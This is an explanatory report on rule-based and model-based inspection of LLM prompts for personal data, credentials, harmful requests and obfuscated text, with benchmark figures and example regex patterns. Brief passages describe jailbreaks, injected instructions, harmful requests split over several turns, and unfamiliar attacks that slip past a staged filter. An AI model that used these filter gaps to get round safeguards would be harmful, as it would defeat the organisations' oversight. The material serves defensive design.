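# Rule-based inspection and policy engines for filtering LLM prompts

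## What prompt inspection is and how a request passes through it

Prompt inspection means checking text sent to a large language model before the model processes it. An organisation places software between its users and the model, and the software lets each prompt through, alters it, holds it or rejects it. The software checks separately for several kinds of content, called dimensions. Four dimensions matter most: personal data, credentials (passwords, access keys and other secrets that open an account or service), harmful requests, and obfuscation (encoded or disguised text).

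The first two are there because people paste sensitive information into prompts. Harmonic Security, a vendor of data protection for AI tools, sampled one million prompts that workers sent to 300 tools between April and June 2025. It found sensitive information in 4.4% of them and in 22% of 20,000 uploaded files, according to Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025). Research on chatbot conversations gives much higher figures. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) finds personal information in 34.5% of messages, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) finds personal data in 35% of conversations. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The 34.5% includes mentions of a user's job, location or state of mind, most of which a company's security team would ignore, and software that stopped every message counted in that figure would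 interrupt about a third of traffic.

The problem seems to be growing. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports a 93% rise in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data. *'The risks of AI spread faster'* (Moore, 2026) reports that workers give AI tools logins and even passwords to make their jobs easier. Written policy alone does not prevent this. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey covered by TechInformed, nearly half of employees admitted to using AI in ways that break their company's rules.

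Harmful requests differ because the problem is what the user wants back. Some users ask for malicious code, and others write a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model past its safety training. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025), the network company's account of its own inspection product, separates content from intent for this reason. A user who gives a home address and asks for the nearest grocery store has disclosed personal data, while a user who asks for Jane Doe's address and date of birth is trying to obtain it. A pattern that matches addresses won't flag the second prompt, because it doesn't contain one.

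### Ancestry and vocabulary

Prompt inspection descends from three older kinds of software: firewalls, data loss prevention (DLP) and content moderation. Network firewalls filter traffic by address and protocol, and the later web application firewalls search web requests for known attack strings. *Introducing the Generative Application Firewall (GAF)* (Vendrell Farreny, Jordà Roca et al., 2026) argues that both miss malicious prompts, because these arrive as valid requests and the harm is in their meaning. DLP looks for sensitive data leaving an organisation. It grew up around email, file transfers, storage and employees' devices, and *PROMPTSHIELD* (Keleş, 2026), a master's thesis from Istanbul Technical University, explains that it copes badly with chat prompts, which exist only briefly in a browser before they are sent. Content moderation contributed classifiers that score text for toxicity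 and abuse, which platforms first applied to public posts.

The vocabulary is still unsettled, but Vendrell Farreny and colleagues, who work for the security vendor NeuralTrust, offer working definitions. A guardrail is any constraint on what a model may do, such as a template, filter or validation step, and it can act on the model's answer as well as on the prompt. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, sorts them by whether they act before, during or after the model runs. Prompt inspection belongs to the first group. A prompt guard is a narrower term for a model that reads prompts and blocks restricted topics and injections (instructions planted to override the application's own). An AI gateway is middleware between applications and model providers that handles routing, usage limits, logging and caching. It doesn't have to inspect prompts, but it is a convenient place to do so.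 Data loss prevention (DLP) aims to stop company data from leaking, so it doesn't cover a request for malware unless the prompt also contains such data.

Vendors mix these names. Cloudflare, for example, sells prompt inspection as a feature of its DLP service, uses Meta's Prompt Guard model as one of its detectors, and calls the resulting policies guardrails.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a support engineer copies part of a server log into the company's chat assistant and asks why a customer's connection keeps failing. The log contains the customer's email address, a live access key and a certificate in Base64, an encoding that writes binary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The certificate is harmless, since a server shows its certificate to anyone who connects.

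The inspecting software first has to intercept the prompt. Cloudflare's gateway receives the web request and matches it to a known application, such as ChatGPT, and then to an action within that application, such as sending a prompt. Chat sites use undocumented interfaces and different encodings, so the gateway needs this identification to choose the right decoder. It can then extract the prompt and the conversation identifier from the request.

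Next, the software normalises the text, which means converting it to a standard form. For example, it removes invisible characters so that a pattern written to match an unbroken access key still works when the key has a zero-width space in the middle.

The normalised text goes to the detectors. A detector may be a pattern, a checksum, a classifier or a language model, and each one scores the prompt on a single dimension with a number between 0 and 1. For the engineer's prompt the scores are:

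- personal data 0.97
- credentials 0.99
- harmful request 0.12
- obfuscation 0.70

The certificate accounts for the last of these, because a long block of Base64 looks the same whether it encodes a certificate or a concealed instruction. The four scores are also not fully comparable. A pattern returns whatever score its author assigned to a match, while a classifier's score depends on its training data, so 0.70 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.70 from another.

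A threshold turns each score into a verdict. Any threshold between 0.12 and 0.97 gives the same verdicts for the first three dimensions: personal data and credentials are present, and a harmful request is absent. The obfuscation verdict varies within that range, because the certificate counts as a detection at 0.60 but not at 0.80.

The policy engine then evaluates its rules. Each rule pairs a condition with an action and usually has a priority. The condition tests the verdicts and can also test who is asking. In Cloudflare's example, a rule blocks prompts that request personal data when they come from engineering, marketing, product or finance staff, but the human resources team may send them. Keleş's policy engine similarly maps one sensitivity label to allow, warn or block according to the user's role. The support engineer's prompt might match three rules: one that denies live credentials,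 one that redacts personal data, and one that refers obfuscated text to a person. These actions are incompatible, so the engine also needs a combining method, a procedure for reaching one decision when several rules match.

The software carries out that decision and writes a log record. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues recommend recording the policy identifier, the rationale and the conversation identifier. The conversation identifier lets a security team read a prompt alongside the rest of the conversation, which matters because some attackers spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking turns. But a log that keeps the full prompt also keeps the access key. Cloudflare therefore encrypts the captured text with a public key that the customer supplies, so that Cloudflare itself cannot read it.

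### Where inspection can run

An organisation can run these steps in several places, and the choice determines which prompts the software can read at all.

A library inside an application has the most context. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts a redactor between the code that assembles a prompt and the code that calls the model. The application often has the name of the person whose record it is handling, so the redactor can search for that name directly instead of inferring which words are names. The model provider, the application's logs and its debugging traces all receive the same placeholders. However, a library protects only one application and does not cover what employees type into a public chatbot.

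A gateway covers more traffic but has less context. An AI gateway reads the prompts of every application that sends its model calls through it. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes one at PayPal. A network gateway such as Cloudflare's reads employees' web traffic, including traffic to public chatbots, but it can read prompts only for services whose formats it can decode. When Cloudflare's product launched in August 2025, it supported Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. *Building layered protection* (Ma, 2025), a Microsoft announcement, says network inspection also reaches desktop applications, plugins and browsers that the employer does not manage.

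Browser inspection checks text as the user types it, before it leaves the machine. Ma describes a version of Microsoft's Edge browser that can block typed prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Endpoint software, installed on the device, handles pasting and file uploads. According to Microsoft's *Deploy Endpoint and Browser DLP Policies for AI Data Locations*, it can also restrict copying and printing. Both methods work only when the employee uses a browser or device that the organisation controls, so neither helps when someone photographs a screen and uploads the picture from a private phone.

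The model provider receives every prompt sent to its service, from any device or application. This makes it a good place to filter harmful requests, since a request for malware does no damage until the model answers it. However, Keleş points out that a provider's filters do not stop sensitive information from reaching the provider. By the time they run, the engineer's access key is already on someone else's servers.

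### Cheap checks before costly ones

Some detectors need much more computation than others, so designers usually run the least demanding ones first. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system with three input stages. The first matches patterns for structured secrets, such as access keys and card numbers, in under a millisecond. The second uses a named-entity recognition model, which identifies names of people, projects or customers from context. The third compares the prompt's meaning with a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts drawn from the company's internal documents, to catch confidential material that has no fixed form. The system blocks the prompt if a finding is high-risk, shows a warning that the user must confirm if it is medium-risk, and substitutes a placeholder if it is low-risk.

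Their case study resembles the support engineer's situation. A developer chasing an authentication error pastes a live production key, and the first stage matches it. The system blocks the prompt and explains why. The developer replaces the key with a placeholder and resends the prompt, which then goes through.

Whether the later stages earn their cost is a question of counting errors. Desai and colleagues tested SafeGPT on a set of synthetic business prompts, and their published percentages correspond to these counts:

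| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Safe prompts | 22 | 6 | 28 |

Recall is the share of true cases caught, here 15 of 22, or 68%. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, 15 of 37, or 41%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts flagged, 22 of 28, or 79%. Raising a detector's threshold makes it flag fewer prompts, which lowers the false-positive rate and usually recall. A detector's operating point is the chosen threshold and the resulting error rates.

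These results favour the first stage and give little support to the two more resource-intensive ones, though the test sets are small. On the same 50 prompts, patterns alone caught 15 unsafe prompts, as many as all three stages together, with 14 false alarms instead of 22. A keyword list caught all 22 unsafe prompts, also with 14 false alarms. On a second test set, with 60 unsafe prompts containing personal data, SafeGPT's three input stages caught 40, the same number as patterns alone. Desai and colleagues also give headline figures of 92% precision and 87% recall, which do not match their results tables.

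A larger experiment gives stronger, though qualified, support for staging. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a jailbreak filter that runs pattern matching first, then a small classifier on an ordinary processor, then a neural network on a graphics processor (GPU). By default, a stage blocks a prompt that scores above 0.65, allows one that scores below 0.35, and sends anything in between to the next stage. The individual classifiers they priced cost from $0.17 to $13.54 per million requests. When the test attacks came from the same sources as the training data, only 1.9% of prompts reached the GPU.

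The staged filter saved money but was slower and less accurate than its GPU model alone. It took about 33 milliseconds per prompt, against 24 for the GPU model, and scored 0.91 against 0.96 on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It did far worse on attacks from sources absent from the training data. The small classifier labeled 72% of them harmless with enough confidence that they never reached the GPU, whereas the GPU model alone caught 97.5%. A staged filter sends a prompt to the next stage only when the first stage returns an uncertain score, and an unfamiliar attack may well get a confident one.

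Speed is a fairly weak reason to run detectors in stages. Yashwant and colleagues found that their slowest redactor took a median of 38 milliseconds, compared with 9,120 milliseconds for the model call. An organisation with modest traffic could run every detector on every prompt, and Cloudflare runs its detection models in parallel.

Stopping before all four checks finish also leaves the policy engine with an incomplete set of scores. If the inspection ends when a pattern matches the access key, no detector scores the email address or the certificate. The engineer deletes the key, tries again, and gets a second refusal over text that was in the first prompt.

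## Detecting personal data

The law defines personal data broadly. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable living person, which can include a job title or an opinion. A detector needs a narrower definition, with a list of categories and a rule for what counts in each. Researchers usually call the information these detectors look for personally identifiable information (PII).

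Detectors differ widely in the categories of personal data they cover. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin of Cisco, 2026) covers twelve kinds of structured identifier, such as passport, phone and bank account numbers, but not names. OpenAI Privacy Filter, a model released for public download in April 2026, has eight categories, including names, addresses and private dates. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses 51, including religion, trade union membership and allergies. Of the three, only *REDACT* would therefore treat a mention of someone's penicillin allergy as personal data.

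### Hard cases

Even when two lists share a category, they can define it differently. Hsu and Berlin's detector flags a business phone number, while Privacy Filter does not, because its definition covers only numbers associated with a private person. Hsu and Berlin argue that a broad detector leaves the choice to each application, whereas a company that needs more than a narrow one covers probably has to retrain it. That is a fair point, but a broad detector also flags the phone numbers in email signatures, so a later rule has to distinguish the company's switchboard number from a customer's mobile number.

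Hsu and Berlin count the last four digits of a card number as personal data if the text makes clear what they are, as in "My credit card number ends in 4327". Vats and colleagues also count them, as a partial disclosure. Four digits have no distinctive format, so a detector can recognize them only from the surrounding words.

Vats and colleagues record, for every item in their benchmark, whether the text actually discloses something about a person. "Religion: Hindu" in an employee record does, but the word "Religion" in a policy on hate speech does not. A developer who tests a form with an invented name and address also discloses nothing, but those details look exactly like real ones.

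Under Hsu and Berlin's rules, the label for a number that looks like a card number depends on what the text calls it rather than on its digits. The rules leave 4111 1111 1111 1111 unlabelled when the text calls it an order number. They label 1234-5678-9012-3456 when the text calls it a credit card number, even though it fails the arithmetic check that real card numbers pass.

### Presence, sensitivity and need

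Much of this disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: whether an identifier is present, whether it is sensitive in this setting, and whether the user's task requires it.

People agree more on an item's type than on its sensitivity. When two annotators checked 510 items from REDACT, their judgements matched the benchmark's labels for type 99.1% of the time. On whether sensitivity was high, medium or low, agreement was 90.5%, with a kappa of only 0.25. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and these two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement, which happens when most items fall in the same tier. A policy that depends on fine grades of sensitivity therefore requires a detector to make distinctions that trained people make inconsistently.

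The third question depends on what the user wants to know. *CAPID* (Ponomarenko, Abedini and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse supervisor with back pain who lives in Springfield, has two children and asks how to feel less tired after long shifts. Only the job and the back pain matter to the answer. If a filter masks all four details, the model has to give advice without knowing the user's job or complaint.

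Formally, a prompt consists of a context *C* and a question *Q*. The detector finds spans *p*₁ to *p*ₙ (continuous stretches of text) in the context and gives each one a type. A relevance function *r*(*p*, *Q*) then returns 1 if the answer needs the span and 0 if it doesn't. Because *r* depends on *Q*, the same town name can score 0 in a question about tiredness and 1 in a question about local clinics, which a fixed list of categories cannot reproduce.

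In Ponomarenko and colleagues' dataset of 2,307 examples, answering the question requires a health detail 56% of the time and an occupation 52% of the time, but a name only 1% of the time and a code, such as an account number, almost never. This suggests that a filter could remove names and codes without making the answers much worse. However, the result is partly due to how they made the dataset, because they generated each scenario around a pair of relevant details and excluded names and codes from those pairs. The conclusion is plausible for requests for advice, but it would be wrong for an employee who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a named customer.

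Models are worse at judging whether personal details are relevant to a query than at detecting them. On 150 excerpts from Reddit, GPT-4.1-mini found 91% of the personal details but judged relevance correctly for only 69% of those it found. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Ponomarenko and colleagues trained for the task reached 80%, down from 93% on synthetic text. Shen (2026) also reports in *PII-Bench* that models detect personal data adequately but struggle to identify which details a query needs.

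Masking only the personal details that are irrelevant to a question produces better answers than masking all of them. Ponomarenko and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each Reddit question twice, once with every detected detail masked and once with only the irrelevant ones masked. As judges, GPT-4 chose the second answer in 80% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it in 79%.

### Patterns and checksums

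The oldest detection method is the regular expression, a short pattern that describes the format of a piece of text. The expression `[0-9]{3}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{4}` matches groups of three, two and four digits separated by hyphens, the usual format of a US Social Security number. It runs almost instantly, and anyone who can read it knows exactly what it will match. But it also matches part numbers in the same format and misses Social Security numbers written without hyphens.

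The standard rule-based system in this research is Presidio, an open-source framework that Microsoft originally developed. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) describes it as a combination of regular expressions and spaCy, a general language-processing library that finds names and places. Presidio recognises 18 types of personal data.

Some identifiers contain a check digit, which lets software test a match with arithmetic. Payment cards use the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A valid number gives a multiple of ten. For 4111 1111 1111 1111, a well-known test number, the steps are:

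| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original digits | 4111 1111 1111 1111 |
| After doubling every second digit from the right | 8121 2121 2121 2121 |
| Sum | 8 + (8 × 1) + (7 × 2) = 30 |

Since 30 is a multiple of ten, the number passes. If someone mistypes the final digit as 2, the sum is 31 and the number fails. The check is designed to catch errors in a single digit, and it catches all of them.

The Luhn check is less good at telling card numbers from other numbers. Whatever the first fifteen digits are, exactly one final digit makes the Luhn sum a multiple of ten, so about one random sixteen-digit number in ten passes. A shop with sixteen-digit order numbers would see about a tenth of them flagged as cards. Checking that the number starts with digits that a card network uses removes some of these false matches, but not an order number that begins with a 4.

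### Context words

Rule-based systems check ambiguous numbers by looking for nearby words that support the match. A nine-digit number near "SSN" or "social security" is probably a Social Security number, while the same digits near "invoice" are probably not. Presidio and Microsoft's data loss prevention products work this way.

Hsu and Berlin compared their own labels for five kinds of number with the original labels in AI4Privacy, a synthetic dataset. Where both sets of labels marked an identifier, a word naming its category (a direct context word) appeared somewhere in the text 54.2% of the time. Where only the original labels marked one, the share was 0.24%. A direct context word is therefore strong evidence that an identifier is real by Hsu and Berlin's definition.

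The absence of a direct word is much weaker evidence than its presence, and how much weaker depends on the category. A direct word accompanied 88% of the agreed passport numbers but only 29% of the agreed card numbers, so a rule that required one would have missed about seven in ten of those card numbers. Looser words such as "payment" appeared with 71% of the agreed card numbers, but also with 32% of the disputed ones. Word lists also need translating, and Hsu and Berlin had to compile theirs in all eight of the dataset's languages.

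### Models that mark spans

A token classifier learns such clues from examples. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and labels each one. Privacy Filter works this way. It has 33 labels, one for ordinary text and four for each of its eight categories, which mark whether a token begins a span, continues it, ends it or is the whole span (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, 2026). If each word in "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." is one token, "Ben" begins a name and "Morgan" ends it, "lives" and "at" are ordinary text, and "12", "3rd" and "St." begin, continue and end an address.

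Privacy Filter scores whole sequences of labels and picks the best one that obeys the labelling rules, a procedure called Viterbi decoding. Choosing the most likely label for each token separately could produce invalid sequences, such as a name that ends without having begun. An organisation can choose its operating point by adjusting how readily the filter starts a span and how readily it continues one.

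On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark, the model found 98% of the tokens that belonged to personal data, with 94% precision. De Bourcy and colleagues then ran a more revealing test. They wrote short English texts that contained an identifier with a clue before it ("This is my home landline number"), a clue after it or no clue at all. Recall for six of the eight categories was as follows:

| Category | No clue | Clue after | Clue before |
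|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 96.2% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Name | 88.5% | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| Account number | 79.7% | 91.6% | 100.0% |
| Phone number | 31.8% | 57.4% | 91.9% |
| Date | 22.0% | 49.6% | 89.4% |
| Address | 21.4% | 36.8% | 41.4% |

Some of the low figures in the first column are not failures, because a bare string of digits might be a phone number or a stock code, and by Hsu and Berlin's definition a detector should leave an ambiguous number alone. The address figures are more worrying, because the model missed more than half of the addresses even when the words just before them indicated that an address would follow. A high score on a synthetic benchmark is evidently a weak predictor of how a detector handles text written differently.

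Privacy Filter also applies a fixed definition of private data. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on SPY, a synthetic set of legal and medical questions in which only the asker's personal data is labelled. Precision was 41% because the model also flagged other people's data. Training it on a tenth of SPY's examples raised precision to 96%. An organisation whose policy differs from OpenAI's can change what the model flags only by retraining it.

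### Models that take the categories as input

GLiNER, a family of smaller models, avoids that retraining. The user supplies category names along with the text, and the model scores spans against those names. Someone who needs to find membership numbers can add "membership number" to the list. A later version, GLiNER2, also accepts a description of each category.

This flexibility adds processing time. Hsu and Berlin note that popular versions process the category names again with every input, so a longer and more careful definition slows down every prompt. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) offer a variant that processes the categories once and stores the result, but their deployed system still uses rules for phone numbers and tax identifiers.

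A category name also doesn't fully define the category. For example, "phone number" leaves it unclear whether to include a company's switchboard, so the model's answer depends on how such numbers were treated in its training data.

### Language models as extractors

A general language model can take a much fuller definition of personal data, including exceptions and examples, and list the items it finds. Vats and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stronger models have since succeeded. The models returned each item's text and type but could not reliably give its position, so the researchers searched the original text for each returned string. A redaction system built this way would need the same step, and it would fail to remove an item if the model had changed even one character of it.

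Detecting personal data with an outside provider's model requires sending the data to that provider, so Ponomarenko and colleagues trained small local models instead.

Hsu and Berlin wrote a detailed definition for each of their twelve categories and had GPT-5 Mini use these to label 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets. They then trained a small token classifier on the labels. GPT-5 Mini is used only once, before deployment, and never processes live prompts. The classifier will learn any consistent mistakes in the labels.

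### What the benchmarks show

REDACT allows the most direct comparison of these methods. Vats and colleagues ran five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records, 40 in each of 25 languages. In the first column, a detection is correct if it overlaps a true item of the same type. In the second, it must match the exact start and end.

| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact span | Recall, high-sensitivity items |
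|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

The gap between 0.07 and 0.77 mostly reflects what the high-sensitivity group contains. Apart from dates of birth, it covers information such as religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, criminal offences and medical conditions, none of which has a fixed format that a regular expression could match. Card and passport numbers, which patterns are meant for, are in the medium group. Vats and colleagues add that synthetic text may state such things more plainly than real people do, which would inflate the language models' scores. The mix of languages probably lowers Presidio's score too, since only 40 of the records are in English.

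The results for incomplete identifiers are more relevant to prompts. Presidio found 2% of partial items, such as initials or the last digits of a number, while GPT-4.1 found 78% and Claude found 84%. A third group, which Vats and colleagues call obfuscated, matters less here because it includes text that someone has already masked, such as "[NAME]", which a prompt filter does not need to catch.

Scores were much lower on Jha's PIIBench, which merges ten public datasets. Jha tested eight systems on a sample with 3,383 labelled items. Presidio had the highest F1, at 0.14, and the lowest was 0.04.

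Jha counted only exact span matches, which explains some but not all of this. In REDACT, the same requirement cut Privacy Filter's score by two thirds but the other four detectors' scores by only 5% to 26%. Even if it had cut Presidio's score by two thirds in Jha's test, Presidio would have scored only about 0.42 without it.

Mismatched categories also lower the scores. About a quarter of the labelled items (873) are tags from company financial reports, such as revenue and earnings per share, which are not personal data. Presidio found none of them, but leaving them out raises its recall only from 13% to about 17%. Other categories are also odd. The credit card category includes security codes and the names of card issuers. "Person" and "name" are separate categories, so a system may find a name but get no credit because it labelled it a person.

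Other results suggest a fault in the scoring itself. Presidio's F1 on email addresses was 0.13, although they are among the easiest items to find with a pattern. Piiranha, a detector whose training data supplied almost a quarter of the benchmark's records, scored 0.05 overall. Presidio also found none of the 23 credit card items, perhaps because some synthetic card numbers are invalid. One that Hsu and Berlin quote from a related dataset, 6518154446209804, fails the Luhn checksum with a sum of 76, so a detector that applies the checksum would correctly reject the number but be scored as missing it. PIIBench is good evidence that merging datasets is difficult, but weak evidence of how much personal data a detector would miss in real prompts.

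### When only the labels change

Hsu and Berlin measured the effect of labels directly. They first set each detector's threshold on 100,000 real chatbot conversations from the WildChat collection, so that it raised false alarms in at most 0.1% of them for each category. Using real conversations matters because benchmarks contain far more personal data than ordinary traffic does. In the Russian-language benchmark that accompanies GLiNER Guard, for example, 79% of the examples contain some. Because the 0.1% limit applies to each of the twelve categories separately, up to 1.2% of conversations could still trigger a false alarm.

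With the thresholds fixed, they ran the detectors on AI4Privacy and scored the outputs twice, once against their own labels and once against the dataset's original labels. The table shows recall for their detector and for the best of three competing detectors in each category.

| Category | Cisco, new labels | Cisco, original labels | Best rival, new labels | Best rival, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
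| Email address | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 79.7% | 94.8% | 95.3% |
| Credit card | 97.6% | 95.5% | 68.5% | 57.3% |
| Passport | 96.7% | 74.0% | 82.5% | 19.7% |
| Driver's licence | 90.9% | 30.6% | 72.3% | 18.5% |
| Social Security | 92.3% | 23.7% | 49.4% | 12.6% |

For Social Security numbers, the Cisco detector's recall falls by 69 percentage points when only the labels change. The original labels mark many strings as personal data even though nothing in the sentence identifies them as such. One example is a reminder to bring "your YV9022888", which the dataset labels a passport number. In five categories, 59% to 86% of all positive examples are positive only under the original labels.

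The new labels are not necessarily right. Hsu and Berlin used two other language models to judge a sample of these disputed examples, and the models' judgments matched the new labels 68% and 72% of the time. Some of the rest contained real evidence that the new labels did not reflect, such as a number in the Swiss social security format.

The comparison also favours the Cisco detector because Hsu and Berlin used their own definitions to decide what counted as a false alarm on WildChat. A competing detector that flags bare numbers produces more false alarms under those definitions, so it has to run at a higher threshold, which lowers its recall under both sets of labels. The Cisco detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in 9 of 14 under the original ones. Privacy Filter had higher recall on AI4Privacy's phone numbers under both.

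The speed results depend much less on definitions. On the same graphics processor, the four models performed as follows:

| Model | Peak memory (GiB) | Median time per input (ms) | Inputs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco detector | 0.33 | 19.9 | 59.65 |
| Fastino GLiNER2 | 5.77 | 26.6 | 30.78 |
| NVIDIA GLiNER | 11.03 | 76.5 | 13.43 |
| Privacy Filter | 6.25 | 173.9 | 6.05 |

A larger version of the Cisco model, with about twice as many parameters, improved average recall by less than one percentage point. Good labels seem to matter more than a bigger model for detecting structured identifiers. Language coverage remains a weakness. For card, Social Security and tax numbers that both sets of labels accept, the small detector's recall was at least 97% in English and five other European languages but only about 65% in Hindi and Telugu.

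### Conversations with several turns

Most of these tests use single passages, but people talk to chatbots over several turns. If a support bot asks for an account number and the user types only digits, the clue to what the digits mean is in the previous message. A detector that reads only the latest prompt lacks that clue, as Privacy Filter does when a passage contains none.

Giving the detector the whole conversation helps only if it can connect distant parts. De Bourcy and colleagues tested this with texts in which a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Privacy Filter's recall fell as the distance grew. They suggest the training data contained too few such cases, but the model's design also limits this distance. Each of its eight layers lets a token draw on the 128 tokens to either side, so information can travel at most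 1,024 tokens. A definition further back than that can't influence how the model labels the number, even though the model accepts inputs of 128,000 tokens.

PII-TRACE, a benchmark by Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses powerful language models to label multilingual conversations between users and assistants. Hsu and Berlin cite it as evidence that detectors that do well on existing benchmarks can still flag a lot of harmless traffic. This is partly why they used real conversations to set their thresholds.

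### Which identifiers suit patterns

Patterns work best for email and IP addresses, because their format is usually enough to identify them. Patterns can even beat learned models, since a regular expression finds an IP address wherever it appears. Hsu and Berlin found that one dataset's original labels omitted many IP addresses inside web addresses. Once the labels included these, NVIDIA's GLiNER model, whose training data came from the same source, found only 72% of IP addresses.

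A pattern with a Luhn check works well for complete card numbers, with context words to exclude order numbers. Phone numbers are less distinctive, so a pattern match needs context to confirm it. Context matters even more for passport, driving licence, tax and bank account numbers, because their formats vary by country and overlap with one another and with ordinary reference numbers. A learned model is a better choice for these if the organisation works in several languages. Names, street addresses, health details and partial identifiers need a learned model even in a single language.

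*Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) describes a browser filter from the US government's National Design Studio that uses regular expressions to find Social Security and other ID numbers, and a small language model to find names and street addresses. In the support engineer's server log, a pattern would find the customer's email address, but finding the customer's name, if the log included it, would take a model. The chat assistant could explain the failed connection without the email address or the name.

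## Detecting credentials

Credentials such as passwords, private cryptographic keys and API keys (which programs send to identify themselves to a service) differ from personal data because they grant access that the owner can revoke. Revoking a leaked key makes the copy in someone else's logs useless, whereas a leaked date of birth remains accurate.

Many owners never revoke their leaked credentials. GitGuardian, which sells credential scanning, reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) that 64% of the leaked credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026. The annual report also counts 28.65 million new credentials in public code on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Stopping a key before it leaves the organisation means the owner doesn't have to revoke it.

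Credentials are also easier to recognise than most personal data, because the issuer chooses their format and often makes it distinctive. In 2025, 55.4% of the credentials that GitGuardian found matched a provider-specific detector. The rest were generic, such as passwords, private keys and custom tokens.

GitGuardian's figures for workplace tools are probably a better guide to credential leaks in prompts than its figures for code. Among its customers' incidents in 2025, 28% occurred only in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, where people often paste keys during urgent troubleshooting. The company rated 56.7% of these as critical, compared with 43.7% of those found only in code.

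### Strings that resemble keys

Much of a detector's work is rejecting text that looks like a credential but grants nothing.

| String | Does it grant access? | How software can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Live key | Yes | Only the issuer can confirm that it works |
| Expired or revoked key | No longer | It looks the same as a live key |
| Test key | Only to a test system | Often by its prefix, such as `sk_test_` |
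| Placeholder | No | By repeated characters, template brackets or words such as "your key here" |
| Hash | Not directly | By its length, though some keys look the same |
| UUID | Usually not | By its five hyphenated groups |

A hash is a fixed-length fingerprint that software computes from other data, such as a file or a password. A UUID (universally unique identifier) is a long number that labels a record or a device. Neither is usually a credential, but someone who obtains the hash of a weak password can try common passwords until one produces the same hash, and some services issue UUIDs as keys.

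Recognizing placeholders matters more in prompts than in code, because a placeholder is what the user should have pasted. In a case study by Desai and colleagues, a developer replaced a live key with a placeholder and sent the prompt again. A filter that couldn't tell placeholders from live keys would have blocked the corrected prompt too.

### Prefixes, lengths and nearby words

The most reliable patterns combine a fixed prefix with a length. Basak, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools*, quote this one for keys to Stripe, a payment service:

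`(sk|pk)_(test|live)_[0-9a-z]{10,32}`

One rule for detecting API keys matches "sk" or "pk", then "test" or "live", then 10 to 32 letters or digits. A match identifies the issuer and shows whether the key is for testing, but it doesn't show that the key is real, since "sk_live_" followed by a row of ones also matches. Encoding a key in Base64 hides the prefix, so the software has to decode such text before scanning it.

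Patterns of this kind take almost no time to run. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a secret scanner that stores its patterns on the local machine. It looks for cloud keys, API keys, code repository tokens and JSON Web Tokens, which are signed tokens that prove a user has logged in. The scanner can report a match or replace it with a placeholder that names its type. It added an average of 0.0092 milliseconds per request. Presidio, running in the same system, added about 2,399 milliseconds, but that figure probably includes start-up time, because Presidio and the scanner together took less time than Presidio alone. Raghav and colleagues measured only the scanner's speed, not how many credentials it finds.

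A list of prefixes also goes out of date. GitGuardian added 105 provider-specific detectors in 2025, and it notes that protection lags each time a new AI company emerges. It found 113,000 new leaked keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that year.

Some keys have no prefix. A key for Strava, a fitness service, is 40 lowercase letters and digits, and so is the identifier that the version control system Git gives every saved change. Scanners therefore accept a match only if a keyword such as "strava" appears within, say, 40 characters of it. This removes many but not all false matches. Basak and colleagues found that TruffleHog, a popular open-source scanner, reported "add-a-file-using-the-" as a GitLab token. The text had the right length and came from the address of a GitLab help page, so the keyword was nearby.

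Keywords are less dependable in prompts than in code. A programmer usually assigns a key to a variable with a name like `api_key`, whereas a chat user may write "try this one" and paste the key. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes a similar problem in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an AI agent. A skill's plain-language instructions can contain credentials, or its code can print them into text that the model then reads. Scanners built for source code do not cover either route.

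### Entropy and its limits

When a key has no known format, scanners often test whether it looks random. They usually do this with Shannon entropy, which measures how varied a string's characters are. If *pᵢ* is the share of the string made up of character *i*, the entropy in bits per character is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

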